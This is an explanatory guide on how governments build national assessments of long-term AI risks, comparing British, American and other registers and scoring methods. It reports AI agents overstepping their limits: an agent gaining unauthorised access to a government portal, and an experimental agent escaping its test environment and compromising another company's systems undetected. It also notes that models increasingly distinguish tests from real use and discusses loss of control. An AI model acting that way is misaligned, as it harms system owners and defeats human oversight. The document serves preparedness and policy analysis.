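# How governments can produce national reports on long-term AI risks: consultation, prioritisation, drafting and peer review

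## What a national report on long-term AI risks is

A national risk assessment is a government's structured judgement of the likelihood and impact of serious risks to the country. It typically covers floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks, and officials use it to decide what to prepare for. A national report on long-term AI risks extends that judgement to artificial intelligence, especially to harms that may occur or last beyond the few years that emergency planners usually consider.

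National risk assessments are fairly new. *National Risk Assessments*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), traces them to the early 2000s, when European governments widened security policy from military defence to civil protection and wanted to consider policing, disaster management and industrial safety together. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) compared the practice of twenty member countries. The resulting list of assessed risks is called a risk register, and it often exists in two versions. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), for example, is the public counterpart of a classified internal assessment.

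### How the standard method works

Britain publishes its method for assessing risks. With river flooding, for example, assessors must first decide how severe a flood to consider, since floods range from an overflowing culvert to a submerged city. They choose a reasonable worst case, the most severe version of a risk that they still judge plausible enough to plan for. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, the entry for this risk in the 2023 register, describes two weeks of rain and a flood that strikes a large urban area at night. Rivers overtop the defences, and homes and businesses may lose essential services for several weeks. The entry also describes a milder variant with fewer breaches and a worse one with surface water flooding on already saturated ground.

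A reasonable worst case helps officials compare risks. They require one for every risk so that they do not set the best case of one against the worst case of another, according to internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) points out that a reasonable worst case is not a prediction of what will most probably happen.

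Numbers come next. The department responsible for the risk estimates the chance that the scenario will occur at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks such as cyber attacks the window is two years, because, as the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains, such threats change faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) sets out the other half of the sum. Assessors score the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions (human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations) and combine the scores into one. They add a rating of their own confidence, and experts from inside and outside government challenge the result. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives the scales, with deaths and economic cost as examples of impact:

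| Score | Chance within the assessment period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

A likelihood-and-impact matrix is a grid with likelihood scores along one side and impact scores along the other. In the 2025 edition, river flooding had an impact score of 4 and a likelihood score of 3, which means a 1–5% chance over five years, or very roughly 0.2–1% in any one year. The scales are logarithmic: one step up in likelihood multiplies the chance by about five, and the bands for deaths grow at about the same rate. A step up on one scale therefore roughly offsets a step down on the other. For example, a 3% chance of 600 deaths and a 15% chance of 120 deaths are in different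 boxes, but both come to 18 expected deaths.

That arithmetic fails at the top of the scale because the highest score has no upper limit. On the measure of deaths, an accident that kills 1,500 people and a catastrophe that kills a million both score 5. This hardly matters for floods in Britain, but it matters a good deal for AI, since some of the harms in dispute are on the scale of a million deaths.

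Planners can also identify the right risk but prepare for the wrong version of it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations did not account for the symptomless transmission that defined Covid-19. The British government has since begun to use several varied scenarios for a risk when one is not enough.

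### Acute risks, chronic risks and neighbouring documents

Acute risks, such as floods, are events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as antibiotic resistance, build up over years and gradually weaken security, the economy or society. The two interact. For example, climate change is a chronic risk that makes severe floods more frequent. The UK government leaves chronic risks out of its risk register and covers them in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* because it considers probability scoring less suitable for them.

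The 2026 guide to the register classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic, but AI also poses acute risks. For example, a slow decline in demand for skilled work is chronic, while an AI-assisted attack on a power grid is acute. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it, might happen in a single incident or at the end of a long handover of decisions. The UK Government partly allows for this by requiring departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, aggravate the acute risks they are responsible for. A national report on AI has to cover both kinds of risk and distinguish between them, because emergency services can respond to acute risks but only years of policy can deal with chronic ones.

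Strategies, forecasts and scenario exercises resemble an assessment but serve different purposes. A strategy, such as Britain's Resilience Action Plan, sets out what the government will do. The UK Government (2026) reports progress on that plan by counting commitments delivered. A forecast states what its makers expect to happen, ideally with a date and a probability. A scenario exercise describes several possible futures in detail so that officials can test plans against them. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration, and deliberately gives no likelihood for any of them. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies in each scenario.

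An assessment may draw on forecasts and scenarios, but it must include a judgement of how serious each risk is, which a scenario need not do. It should leave out decisions about how to respond, because officials who must defend a policy have some reason to play down the risks it doesn't cover.

### Why AI strains the method

Even for floods, counting past cases gives assessors limited help. Records cover only a few of the probabilities that matter, and most places have never had a rare, catastrophic flood. The Environment Agency therefore simulates such floods, as the UK Government's *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* describes. It can do this because we understand how water behaves on land well enough to model it.

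Nobody has a comparable model of advanced AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains what is missing by comparing AI with nuclear power. A nuclear engineer can draw a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event such as damage to the reactor core and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The engineer then gives each a probability and combines them. This method requires a list of possible failures in advance. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error, so the list is never complete. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI, goes further and argues that reasoning with probabilities loses much of its meaning when the range of outcomes cannot be determined.

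AI also changes while officials are writing about it. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. For the June 2026 edition, it had to rewrite the whole evidence base. That edition cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. This length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. Spending two years on a draft does little harm to a flood assessment, but an AI assessment that takes as long may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

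A few companies hold much of the evidence that would help. Developers publish thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they promise extra safeguards, but Mengesha and colleagues note that these differ substantially between firms and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Access to company evidence would not fully solve the problem, because developers' own checks may also miss dangerous capabilities. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

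Experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, reported for the *New York Times* that in September 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists called on the industry to slow down, while many others thought such warnings overinflated. Jackson and colleagues add that experts also disagree about how a catastrophe would unfold. A matrix represents this disagreement poorly because it has only one dot per risk. Suppose that half of a panel puts the chance of some event at 0.1% and the other half at 30%. The average is about 15%, a likelihood score of 4, although every member of the panel would have chosen 1 or 5. Lines around the dot can show that assessors are uncertain, but not that the panel has split into two camps.

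AI risks also often begin in one country and cause harm in another, which floods seldom do. British assessors score mainly domestic harm, even where a risk begins abroad. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* reports that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Australian officials could have examined the portal's defences, but they would have struggled to estimate the likelihood of the intrusion from Australian evidence alone, because that likelihood depended on how OpenAI had built and supervised its agent.

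Mengesha and colleagues would stop ranking AI risks by likelihood and instead ask what a government must be able to do across a wide range of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues want better quantitative models, with independent evaluation and institutions to keep them up to date. Rough numbers may be worth keeping in the meantime, because they could show that a risk belongs on the list even if they are too crude to rank it. *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) found that national risk assessments omit almost all of the largest risks, and that even a deliberately conservative calculation gives those risks far more weight than their absence would suggest.

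### What "long-term" means

A long-term AI risk is one whose main harm may fall beyond the usual planning period of a risk register, or whose effects would last for decades. The harm could still begin soon, and readers who assume it is far off will leave the report to their successors.

Expert opinion gives them little excuse, because a large group of specialists places much of the danger inside the ordinary five-year window. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Its 272 participants judged that, if business continues as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm (roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years. On the British scales that would be impact 5 and likelihood 4 or more, at least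 as high as the 2026 register rates a pandemic. The comparison is loose, because the register counts mainly harm to Britain and the study's threshold is not tied to one country. The percentages are also judgements, subject to every difficulty described above.

### The order of the work

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of risks and changes that are not yet on the agenda. The UK Government's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* recommends foresight tools like this for monitoring emerging trends and uncertainties. Peer review is written criticism of a draft or method by qualified people who did not write it.

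A government that sets out to produce a report of this kind has a decision to make at each step:

1. Mandate. Ministers decide who will write the report, which decisions it should inform, and how much of it the public will see.
2. Time horizon and inclusion rule. The team decides how far ahead to look, and what test a candidate risk must pass to enter the report.
3. Horizon scanning. The team decides where to search for candidates, which of them are really the same risk under two names, and when the list is long enough.
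4. Consultation. The team decides whom to ask among academics, companies, civil society and the public, and what each group may see and change.
5. Ranking. Experts judge the candidates, and the team decides which risks deserve full treatment and whether to attach numbers to them.
6. Drafting. If the subject is too broad for one volume, the team decides what goes into the first edition and what can wait.
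7. Peer review. The team decides who is both qualified and independent enough to criticise the draft, and who has the last word when authors and reviewers disagree.
8. Revision. Ministers decide on the date of the next edition, and on the events that would bring it forward.

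## What governments have produced so far

Britain has published more on long-term AI risks than most countries, but no single public document brings its judgements together. The National Risk Register covers emergencies, the Chronic Risks Analysis covers problems that build up over years, and the science department keeps a separate register for AI. In the United States, by contrast, Congress passed a law requiring a single assessment of threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years, and AI became one of the six hazards the assessment covered.

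### AI in the British register

The UK government added AI to its National Risk Register in August 2023 and classed it as a chronic risk, although Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reports that the register described implications "spanning chronic and acute". CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* (2023) pointed out that the register had no detailed assessment of how AI could threaten the country. Darren Jones, an opposition MP at the time, complained that the register barely mentioned AI and called for a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk.

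In July 2026 Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the new edition to Parliament. It has 95 entries: 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* reports seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process, cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Disruption to Russian gas supplies came off the list because Britain now depends less on Russian gas. The release does not name loss of control among the additions.

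The UK Government still classes AI as a chronic risk, and AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The government gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and allowing less skilled attackers to carry them out. This arrangement works well enough for that kind of harm. In late November 2026 a cyber attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and the prime minister said the attackers had used AI tools. A department that had planned for a cyber attack would still have prepared for most of the effects.

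The arrangement works less well when there is no attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that one of its experimental agents had broken out of its test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) says the agent was reportedly outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network while pursuing a harmless task does the same damage as an attacker, but by accident. It is unclear whether such a case belongs under the two-year window for malicious risks or the five-year window for accidents, or which department should plan for it.

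A minister's answer about climate change shows where the difficulty comes from. In October 2025 an MP asked how the register dealt with tipping points, thresholds beyond which the climate may change abruptly or irreversibly. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register covers discrete events likely to occur within two to five years. Officials consider longer trends because these could change the likelihood or impact of the events on the list. This approach covers trends that make a listed emergency worse, such as warming that brings more floods, but it can miss trends that lead to an unlisted one, such as warming that passes a tipping point or AI development that ends in loss of control.

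### The Chronic Risks Analysis

Britain first tried to fit chronic risks into the method it used for floods. Under earlier internal guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, departments were to write the reasonable worst case for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease in that risk over a set period. For antibiotic resistance, for example, assessors would choose a start and an end date, describe how much worse it could get in between, and then score the change like any other scenario. However, the score depends heavily on the dates they choose, and it leaves out harm already happening at the start date.

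In July 2025 the government published the Chronic Risks Analysis, which the UK Government calls its first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks. A joint team from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it. In place of probability scores they built a method from foresight techniques. As the UK Government describes it, the work had three parts:

- Evidence gathering. The team reviewed the literature on each risk and had officials and academics challenge the draft. This mostly supports the description of how things stand today.
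- Futures work. The team took possible developments from scenarios that the government already had, and held workshops where no scenarios existed.
- Impact mapping. The team worked out which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another, and used the links to build harder combined scenarios for testing policy.

The analysis names 26 risks under seven themes. Every full assessment uses the same template, with a definition, current evidence, vulnerabilities, examples of mitigation, possible futures and a diagram of links to other risks. The entries carry no scores, so AI and plant pests get the same treatment, and a minister who can fund work on only one of them gets little help in choosing. The team may have been right that a probability would be spurious here, but they could still have compared the risks in other ways, such as by how bad each could plausibly become or how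 hard it would be to reverse.

One of the 26 risks, end-to-end encryption (which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message), is listed without an assessment. According to a footnote, the analysis of its implications is under review. This is a useful precedent, because a government that cannot yet agree on what to say about a risk can still name it and let readers know that there is a gap.

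The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Much of it concerns harms that people already complain about: biased decisions, loss of privacy, copyright disputes, convincing disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse material. It warns that criminals could tamper with training data, and that automation could reduce income tax receipts if fewer people have jobs. It also describes how a few large technology companies came to dominate the market. The diagram of links connects AI to cyber attacks, organised crime and, most seriously, an attack with biological weapons that AI helped to design.

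The entry's short section on the future predicts that, in the near term, AI-made disinformation will increase mistrust and less sophisticated attackers will gain wider access to AI. It lists job losses and an AI arms race between countries as longer-term uncertainties, without dates. The entry does not mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a remark in the definition that AI could advance faster than the measures meant to keep it safe.

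The team is very unlikely to have overlooked loss of control. The entry cites an annex to *Future risks of frontier AI*, a 2023 Government Office for Science paper whose main text discusses how likely and how harmful loss of control might be. A House of Lords Library briefing of January 2026 draws on that discussion. Officials may have thought the idea was too speculative for a public document or belonged elsewhere. They did not explain the omission, so an outsider cannot tell whether they considered the risk and rejected it.

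The document's longest time horizon appears in its instructions to readers, which describe a workshop where an organisation picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios of how they might combine. The worked example combines AI-designed ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until they pay, with a shortage of cyber defence staff. Participants then trace the consequences two to three years ahead, three to five years ahead, and five to twenty years ahead. The exercise is sensible, but it leaves businesses and charities to think about AI twenty years ahead, and most of them know less about AI than the government does.

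In their foreword, ministers promise a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. The AI entry would be badly out of date by then. Its claim that the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months came from a 2023 government review and was already two years old at publication.

### Where loss of control belongs

The Lords briefing distinguishes two ways in which people might lose control of AI. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to check, because they trust it too much, or because competitors who supervise less are winning. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended.

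In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said publicly that his organisation needed to think about autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight, though he stressed that he was not forecasting Hollywood plots. The Lords briefing reported that experts agreed the systems of the time could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a serious risk.

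In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister did not say whether it would, but pointed to the Chronic Risks Analysis and said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had an AI risk register covering the full spectrum of AI risks to the country, including loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

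A 2023 white paper promised a central function to identify and monitor AI risks, and the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* reported that the department was recruiting a multidisciplinary team to assess risks across sectors. The Central AI Risk Function started in autumn 2023 and works with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The function's register does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check which scenarios it contains, how likely the department thinks they are, or whether anyone independent has reviewed them.

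There are decent reasons to keep loss of control there. The people who understand the subject best work in or near the department, and some of what they know comes from companies that share it in confidence. They can revise a scenario when a new model comes out, without waiting for a national edition, and they can consider events more than five years away.

A risk left out of the main assessment misses out on planning and expert review. The government uses the classified assessment behind the National Risk Register to develop plans for the most severe risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk in that assessment has a lead department, whose work is reviewed by a panel of technical and scientific experts under an independent chair. Hospitals, water companies and local emergency planners use the public version to prepare, and they cannot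 prepare for scenarios they have never seen.

The government's answer to a related question suggests that this matters in practice. An MP asked which mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a junior science minister, described the AI Security Institute's research and the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for work on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. In another answer that day, Narayan promised that the government would remain vigilant about rapid advances. Neither answer named a coordinating mechanism, though one may exist and be secret. But research that makes an incident less likely is different from a plan for responding to one.

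The government had already paid the research organisation RAND for advice on such plans. RAND reported in July 2025 on emergency preparedness for loss of control. According to the Lords briefing, the report recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers set up procedures for raising the alarm and containing an incident. A register entry would be a natural place to set the definition, because departments would then have to base their plans on the same one.

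Nobody can say how likely loss of control is within five years, and this is a common objection to including it in the register. But the register already includes risks for which history offers little help. One is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified, to which assessors give a 5–25% chance. Past pandemics make disease X easier to score than loss of control would be. A better comparison is a nuclear miscalculation between states other than Britain and its allies. No nuclear exchange has ever started that way, so assessors had to reason about how a disaster might unfold without any past cases.

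Britain could also divide the work according to the two routes in the Lords briefing. An active loss of control that disrupted essential services within days would be an acute risk and could have a scenario in the National Risk Register. The gradual surrender of oversight is a chronic risk and would fit the Chronic Risks Analysis. The department's own register could hold the technical detail behind both.

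Pressure for such a step has grown. More than 125 British lawmakers back a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, as a threat to national security. In October 2026 ministers pledged to better prepare the country for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no timetable and no obligation on developers.

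A few weeks later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified a more basic gap. It lists ten weaknesses in Britain's framework for AI safety, and the first is that the framework does not define acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Assessors can estimate that an event has a 2% chance of happening, but the estimate does not show whether the country should tolerate that risk. The committee wants the government to decide which risks are acceptable and to answer to Parliament for the decision.

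### The letter of November 2026

Loss of control, previously marginal in British risk assessment, reached the prime minister's agenda on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs about a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). His office published the four-page letter, dated 29 November, that afternoon. Burnham read out the institute's conclusion that, on the current course, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee ...", although the institute remained highly uncertain.

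The main reason was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes more of the letter. The institute thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. It added that existing safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

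The political response was quick. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by the prime minister, similar to one Jones had asked for in 2023 while in opposition. Burnham also promised to seek an international agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

The letter did in a few days what the registers had not done in three years. Specialists who test the models themselves wrote it, and they did not have to agree on a score with other departments before writing to the prime minister. But the judgement that Burnham quoted contains no scenario, severity or probability. It was probably right as a warning to ministers, but a hospital manager or a grid operator could not plan from it. The public also saw it only because the prime minister asked the institute to release it, which the next prime minister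 might not do.

The institute's evidence may also be incomplete. The parliamentary committee noted that the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will get access to new models before release or be told about incidents. A company worried about what the institute might find could, in principle, show it less.

The latest edition of the National Risk Register came out on 14 July 2026, four and a half months before the letter. The government says it updates the register "at appropriate intervals". A fair test of how far the letter has changed the formal assessment as well as the politics will be whether the next update includes an entry for loss of control.

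### The American assessment

In the United States, the law requires the government to assess such risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill, covers events that could seriously set back human civilisation or end it. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with other departments, report to Congress, and repeat the exercise every ten years.

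Congress required the report to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. The report must also cover severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and dangers from emerging technologies. For each of these threats, it must give separate estimates of likelihood and consequences where these are feasible and credible, so assessors can still include a threat they cannot quantify.

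Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues published the result as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. They kept the list in the Act almost unchanged, but narrowed emerging technologies to AI. This made the task manageable, but they covered other new technologies only where these were relevant to one of the six hazards, as engineered pathogens are to pandemics.

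The team could use astronomical and geological records to estimate reasonably well how often large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions occur. AI has no such record, and the team treated the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain. They saw two kinds of danger. AI could make other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, more likely or more severe. It could also directly destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people without meaningful power over their own affairs. This second danger overlaps with what British officials call loss of control, and it appears in a public document that the American government commissioned.

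The 30-year horizon brought in dangers that the British register would exclude. The ten-year cycle is harder to defend, because it applies to all six hazards but suits the ones that change most slowly. An asteroid estimate from 2024 will still be good in 2034, but AI models changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026 alone, and Congress need not receive another assessment until the 2030s.

Besides the report, the Act requires federal planners to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to their emergency plans and to test it in an exercise. A law can require an assessment much more easily than it can control what the government does next, and national policy on AI has meanwhile gone in another direction. The Associated Press (2026) reports that President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority, and that in September 2026 he dismissed the need for international guardrails.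 The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### How the designs differ

The table compares the three British exercises with the American one. "Not public" means that the government has not released the information, though the department may well have it.

| | UK National Risk Register (2026) | UK Chronic Risks Analysis (2025) | UK AI risk register | US catastrophic risk assessment (2024) |
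|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | government policy | government policy | government policy | Act of Congress |
| Owner | Cabinet Office, with a lead department for each risk | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science | science department | Homeland Security and FEMA; RAND wrote it |
| Time horizon | two years for malicious risks, five for others | medium to long term, without fixed dates | not public | 30 years |
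| Who was consulted | officials, scientists, independent experts, practitioners | departments, devolved nations, external experts | not public | federal departments and outside researchers |
| How AI appears | as a chronic risk that worsens acute ones | as one of 26 risks; no loss of control in its entry | as the whole subject, with loss-of-control scenarios | as one of six hazards |
| Outside review | expert panels with independent chairs | challenge from academics | not public | RAND's own peer review |
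| What is published | a public version of a classified assessment | the full analysis, except on encryption | apparently nothing | the full report |

Of the three documents in the British columns, the one with the strongest review has the shortest horizon and contains the least about AI as a danger in its own right. Outsiders cannot examine the one that deals with loss of control. This may not be deliberate, since different teams produced the documents for different purposes. But none of them gives the government's view of AI over the next 20 years. The government's AI scenarios do not fill this gap, because they end in 2030 and include no likelihoods.

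Ownership matters most when a department has other interests in the subject. The science department is supposed to both control the risks of AI and promote it, and Jarvis mentioned both aims in one sentence of the February answer. By November 2026 Britain had a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If the AI risk register has moved there, the officials who maintain it now answer to ministers who are also responsible for helping companies grow.

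In the Netherlands, by contrast, a network of research institutes and other bodies, coordinated by the public health institute RIVM, produced the government-wide risk analysis of 2022, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid*. The analysts judge the likelihood and impact of scenarios, and ministers use the results in a national security strategy. The institutes depend on public money, so they are not wholly independent, but they do not have to defend a policy on each risk they assess.

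Switzerland offers a way to avoid the dispute about probabilities. For its 2020 report on disasters and emergencies, the Federal Office for Civil Protection estimated how often natural hazards and accidents might occur. Past frequency is a poor guide to deliberate acts such as terrorism, so its experts rated how plausible those scenarios were. These ratings are less precise than percentages, but they let officials compare one deliberate threat with another, which the Chronic Risks Analysis does not.

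The same approach might work for AI. Experts could ask which capabilities a loss-of-control scenario requires, whether current systems have them, and which safeguards would have to fail. The comparison with terrorism is imperfect, because intelligence agencies can often learn what a terrorist group wants, while the aims of a future AI system may be unclear even to the company that trains it. Experts would therefore need to revise their plausibility ratings often and record their reasons, so that their successors could see what had changed.

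Australia had no public national risk assessment in 2025, so officials had no existing list to add AI to. The country has instead built technical expertise. By May 2026 it had an AI Safety Institute, which agreed with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, to collaborate on how to evaluate AI systems and to share research findings. Such an institute can tell ministers what a model can do, but the government still has to decide which department should prepare for the consequences and how much of the budget AI deserves compared with bushfires and floods.

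## Setting the mandate, the time horizon and the inclusion rule

A team should agree on the report's mandate, time horizon and inclusion rule in writing before anyone discusses a particular risk. Once officials know which risks a rule would exclude, they have reasons to adjust it. One department may want to leave out a risk that embarrasses it, and another may want to include one it favours. Written terms don't prevent this, but anyone who changes them later has to do so openly.

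### The mandate

Above all, the mandate should state which decision the report will serve. Emergency planners need detailed scenarios, a finance ministry needs a way to compare AI with other claims on the budget, and a regulator needs to know the level of AI capability at which a danger begins. A report can serve all of these readers, but its authors must know whose needs come first if time runs short.

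Someone also has to be responsible for the report. The centre of government can make other departments contribute to it and then prepare for the risks. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, argue that individual departments cannot manage extreme risks, because they are absorbed in daily business and each considers its own risks important. They also warn that the centre is political and that short election cycles work against long-term plans, so they recommend a central body that stands outside day-to-day politics.

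The owner does not have to write the report. United States law required a 30-year assessment, and RAND (2024) carried it out at the request of two government bodies. Outside authors have less reason to defend existing policy, but officials have better access to intelligence and know which findings a department could act on. One workable compromise is for outsiders to write the report and officials to check it, with a written rule that ministers may correct errors and remove secrets but not change judgements.

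Deciding whether the report may recommend policy is harder. Rival parties can more easily accept a report that stops at assessment, and civil servants can write one without taking sides. But ministers may finish reading it without knowing what to do. The European Commission's *Reporting Guidelines on Disaster Risk Management* (2019) separate assessment from policy by having governments describe their risks in the first part of a template and their priority measures in the third. A team that wants to make recommendations could do the same, so that critics can reject a measure without also rejecting the assessment.

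Some material has to stay secret. A detailed account of how AI could help to design a pathogen might help someone to design one, and companies may refuse to hand over test results that competitors could read. The UK government (2023) withheld information from its register in only a few cases, for national security or commercial reasons. New Zealand kept its whole register secret, at least when Boyd and Wilson were writing. After the 2019 attacks on mosques in Christchurch, officials released part of the terrorism entry in response to a media request. It rated the threat "very high", but outsiders could not tell how officials had rated it before the attacks. Boyd and Wilson conclude that a democratic country should publish most of its register and redact only the most sensitive parts. The mandate could also say that the authors must name any risk whose assessment they withhold, as Britain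 did with encryption.

A mandate can require ministers to respond to the report, even though nothing obliges them to act on it. British governments customarily reply to parliamentary committees within two months. A similar duty here would let outsiders see which findings ministers accept and which they dispute. However, officials who must draft the reply may press the report's authors for findings that are easy to answer, which is another reason to keep ministers away from the judgements.

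### Assumptions that shape the ranking

The same evidence can produce different rankings, depending on technical choices that few readers notice. Boyd and Wilson demonstrated this in their paper on the assumptions behind national risk assessments, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in 2023. They varied four things:

- the time horizon (one year or 50 years)
- the discount rate, the percentage by which assessors reduce the weight of a harm for each year of delay (0% or 3%)
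- the scenario (a challenging version of the risk or the worst case)
- the decision rule, which turns the estimates into an order of priority.

They invented six risks, labelled A to F, with different probabilities and consequences. For simplicity, they compared only expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. The order of priority changed in seven of eight analyses. When they plotted the risks by likelihood and impact, B, D and F all landed near the top right, the corner for the highest priorities, although D's expected deaths were 20 times B's.

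Boyd and Wilson therefore argue that governments should agree on the assumptions, with the public involved, before they look at individual risks. Their demonstration shows that assumptions can change the order of a list of risks, but because its six risks are invented, it cannot show how often this would happen with a real list.

The time horizon and the discount rate change how risks rank by expected deaths only when the risks differ in their timing, for example when one is steady and another is growing. If the yearly chance of every risk stays constant, extending the horizon from one year to 50 multiplies all the expected deaths by 50, and a discount rate reduces them all in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The horizon and the discount rate therefore matter more for AI than for earthquakes, because much of the danger from AI depends on systems that nobody has built yet.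 The choice of scenario, however, can change the ranking whatever the timing.

New evidence can move a risk just as far. Boyd and Wilson cite Kevin Kohler's comparison of national assessments, which shows that Swiss assessors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of a certain severe solar storm from 1 in 80 in 2015 to 1 in 1,700 in 2020 because of a new mathematical analysis. This 21-fold drop is about as large as the gap between D and B, and it had nothing to do with horizons or discount rates.

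Kohler compared how nine European countries rated five hazards that cross borders, including pandemics and nuclear accidents. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a summary from the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, reports noteworthy differences between the ratings, even though the countries' exposure is related. Some of these differences probably arise because the countries assessed different scenarios. The Swiss gave a 1 in 70,000 chance of a volcano affecting Switzerland, while the British figure for eruptions was between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4, so the two teams were very probably assessing different kinds of eruption.

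Assumptions can distort the ranking before a team considers the evidence, although they do not determine it alone. The team can address this by publishing its assumptions in advance and repeating the ranking with different ones. A risk's high ranking needs less justification if it holds under every set of assumptions than if it depends on a 50-year horizon.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a million people and has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. The chance that it happens at least once is 0.2% over two years and about 3% over 30. If the mandate excludes risks with less than a 1% chance of happening within the time horizon, assessors with a two-year horizon will exclude this one and assessors with a 30-year horizon will include it, even though they agree on its annual probability and death toll.

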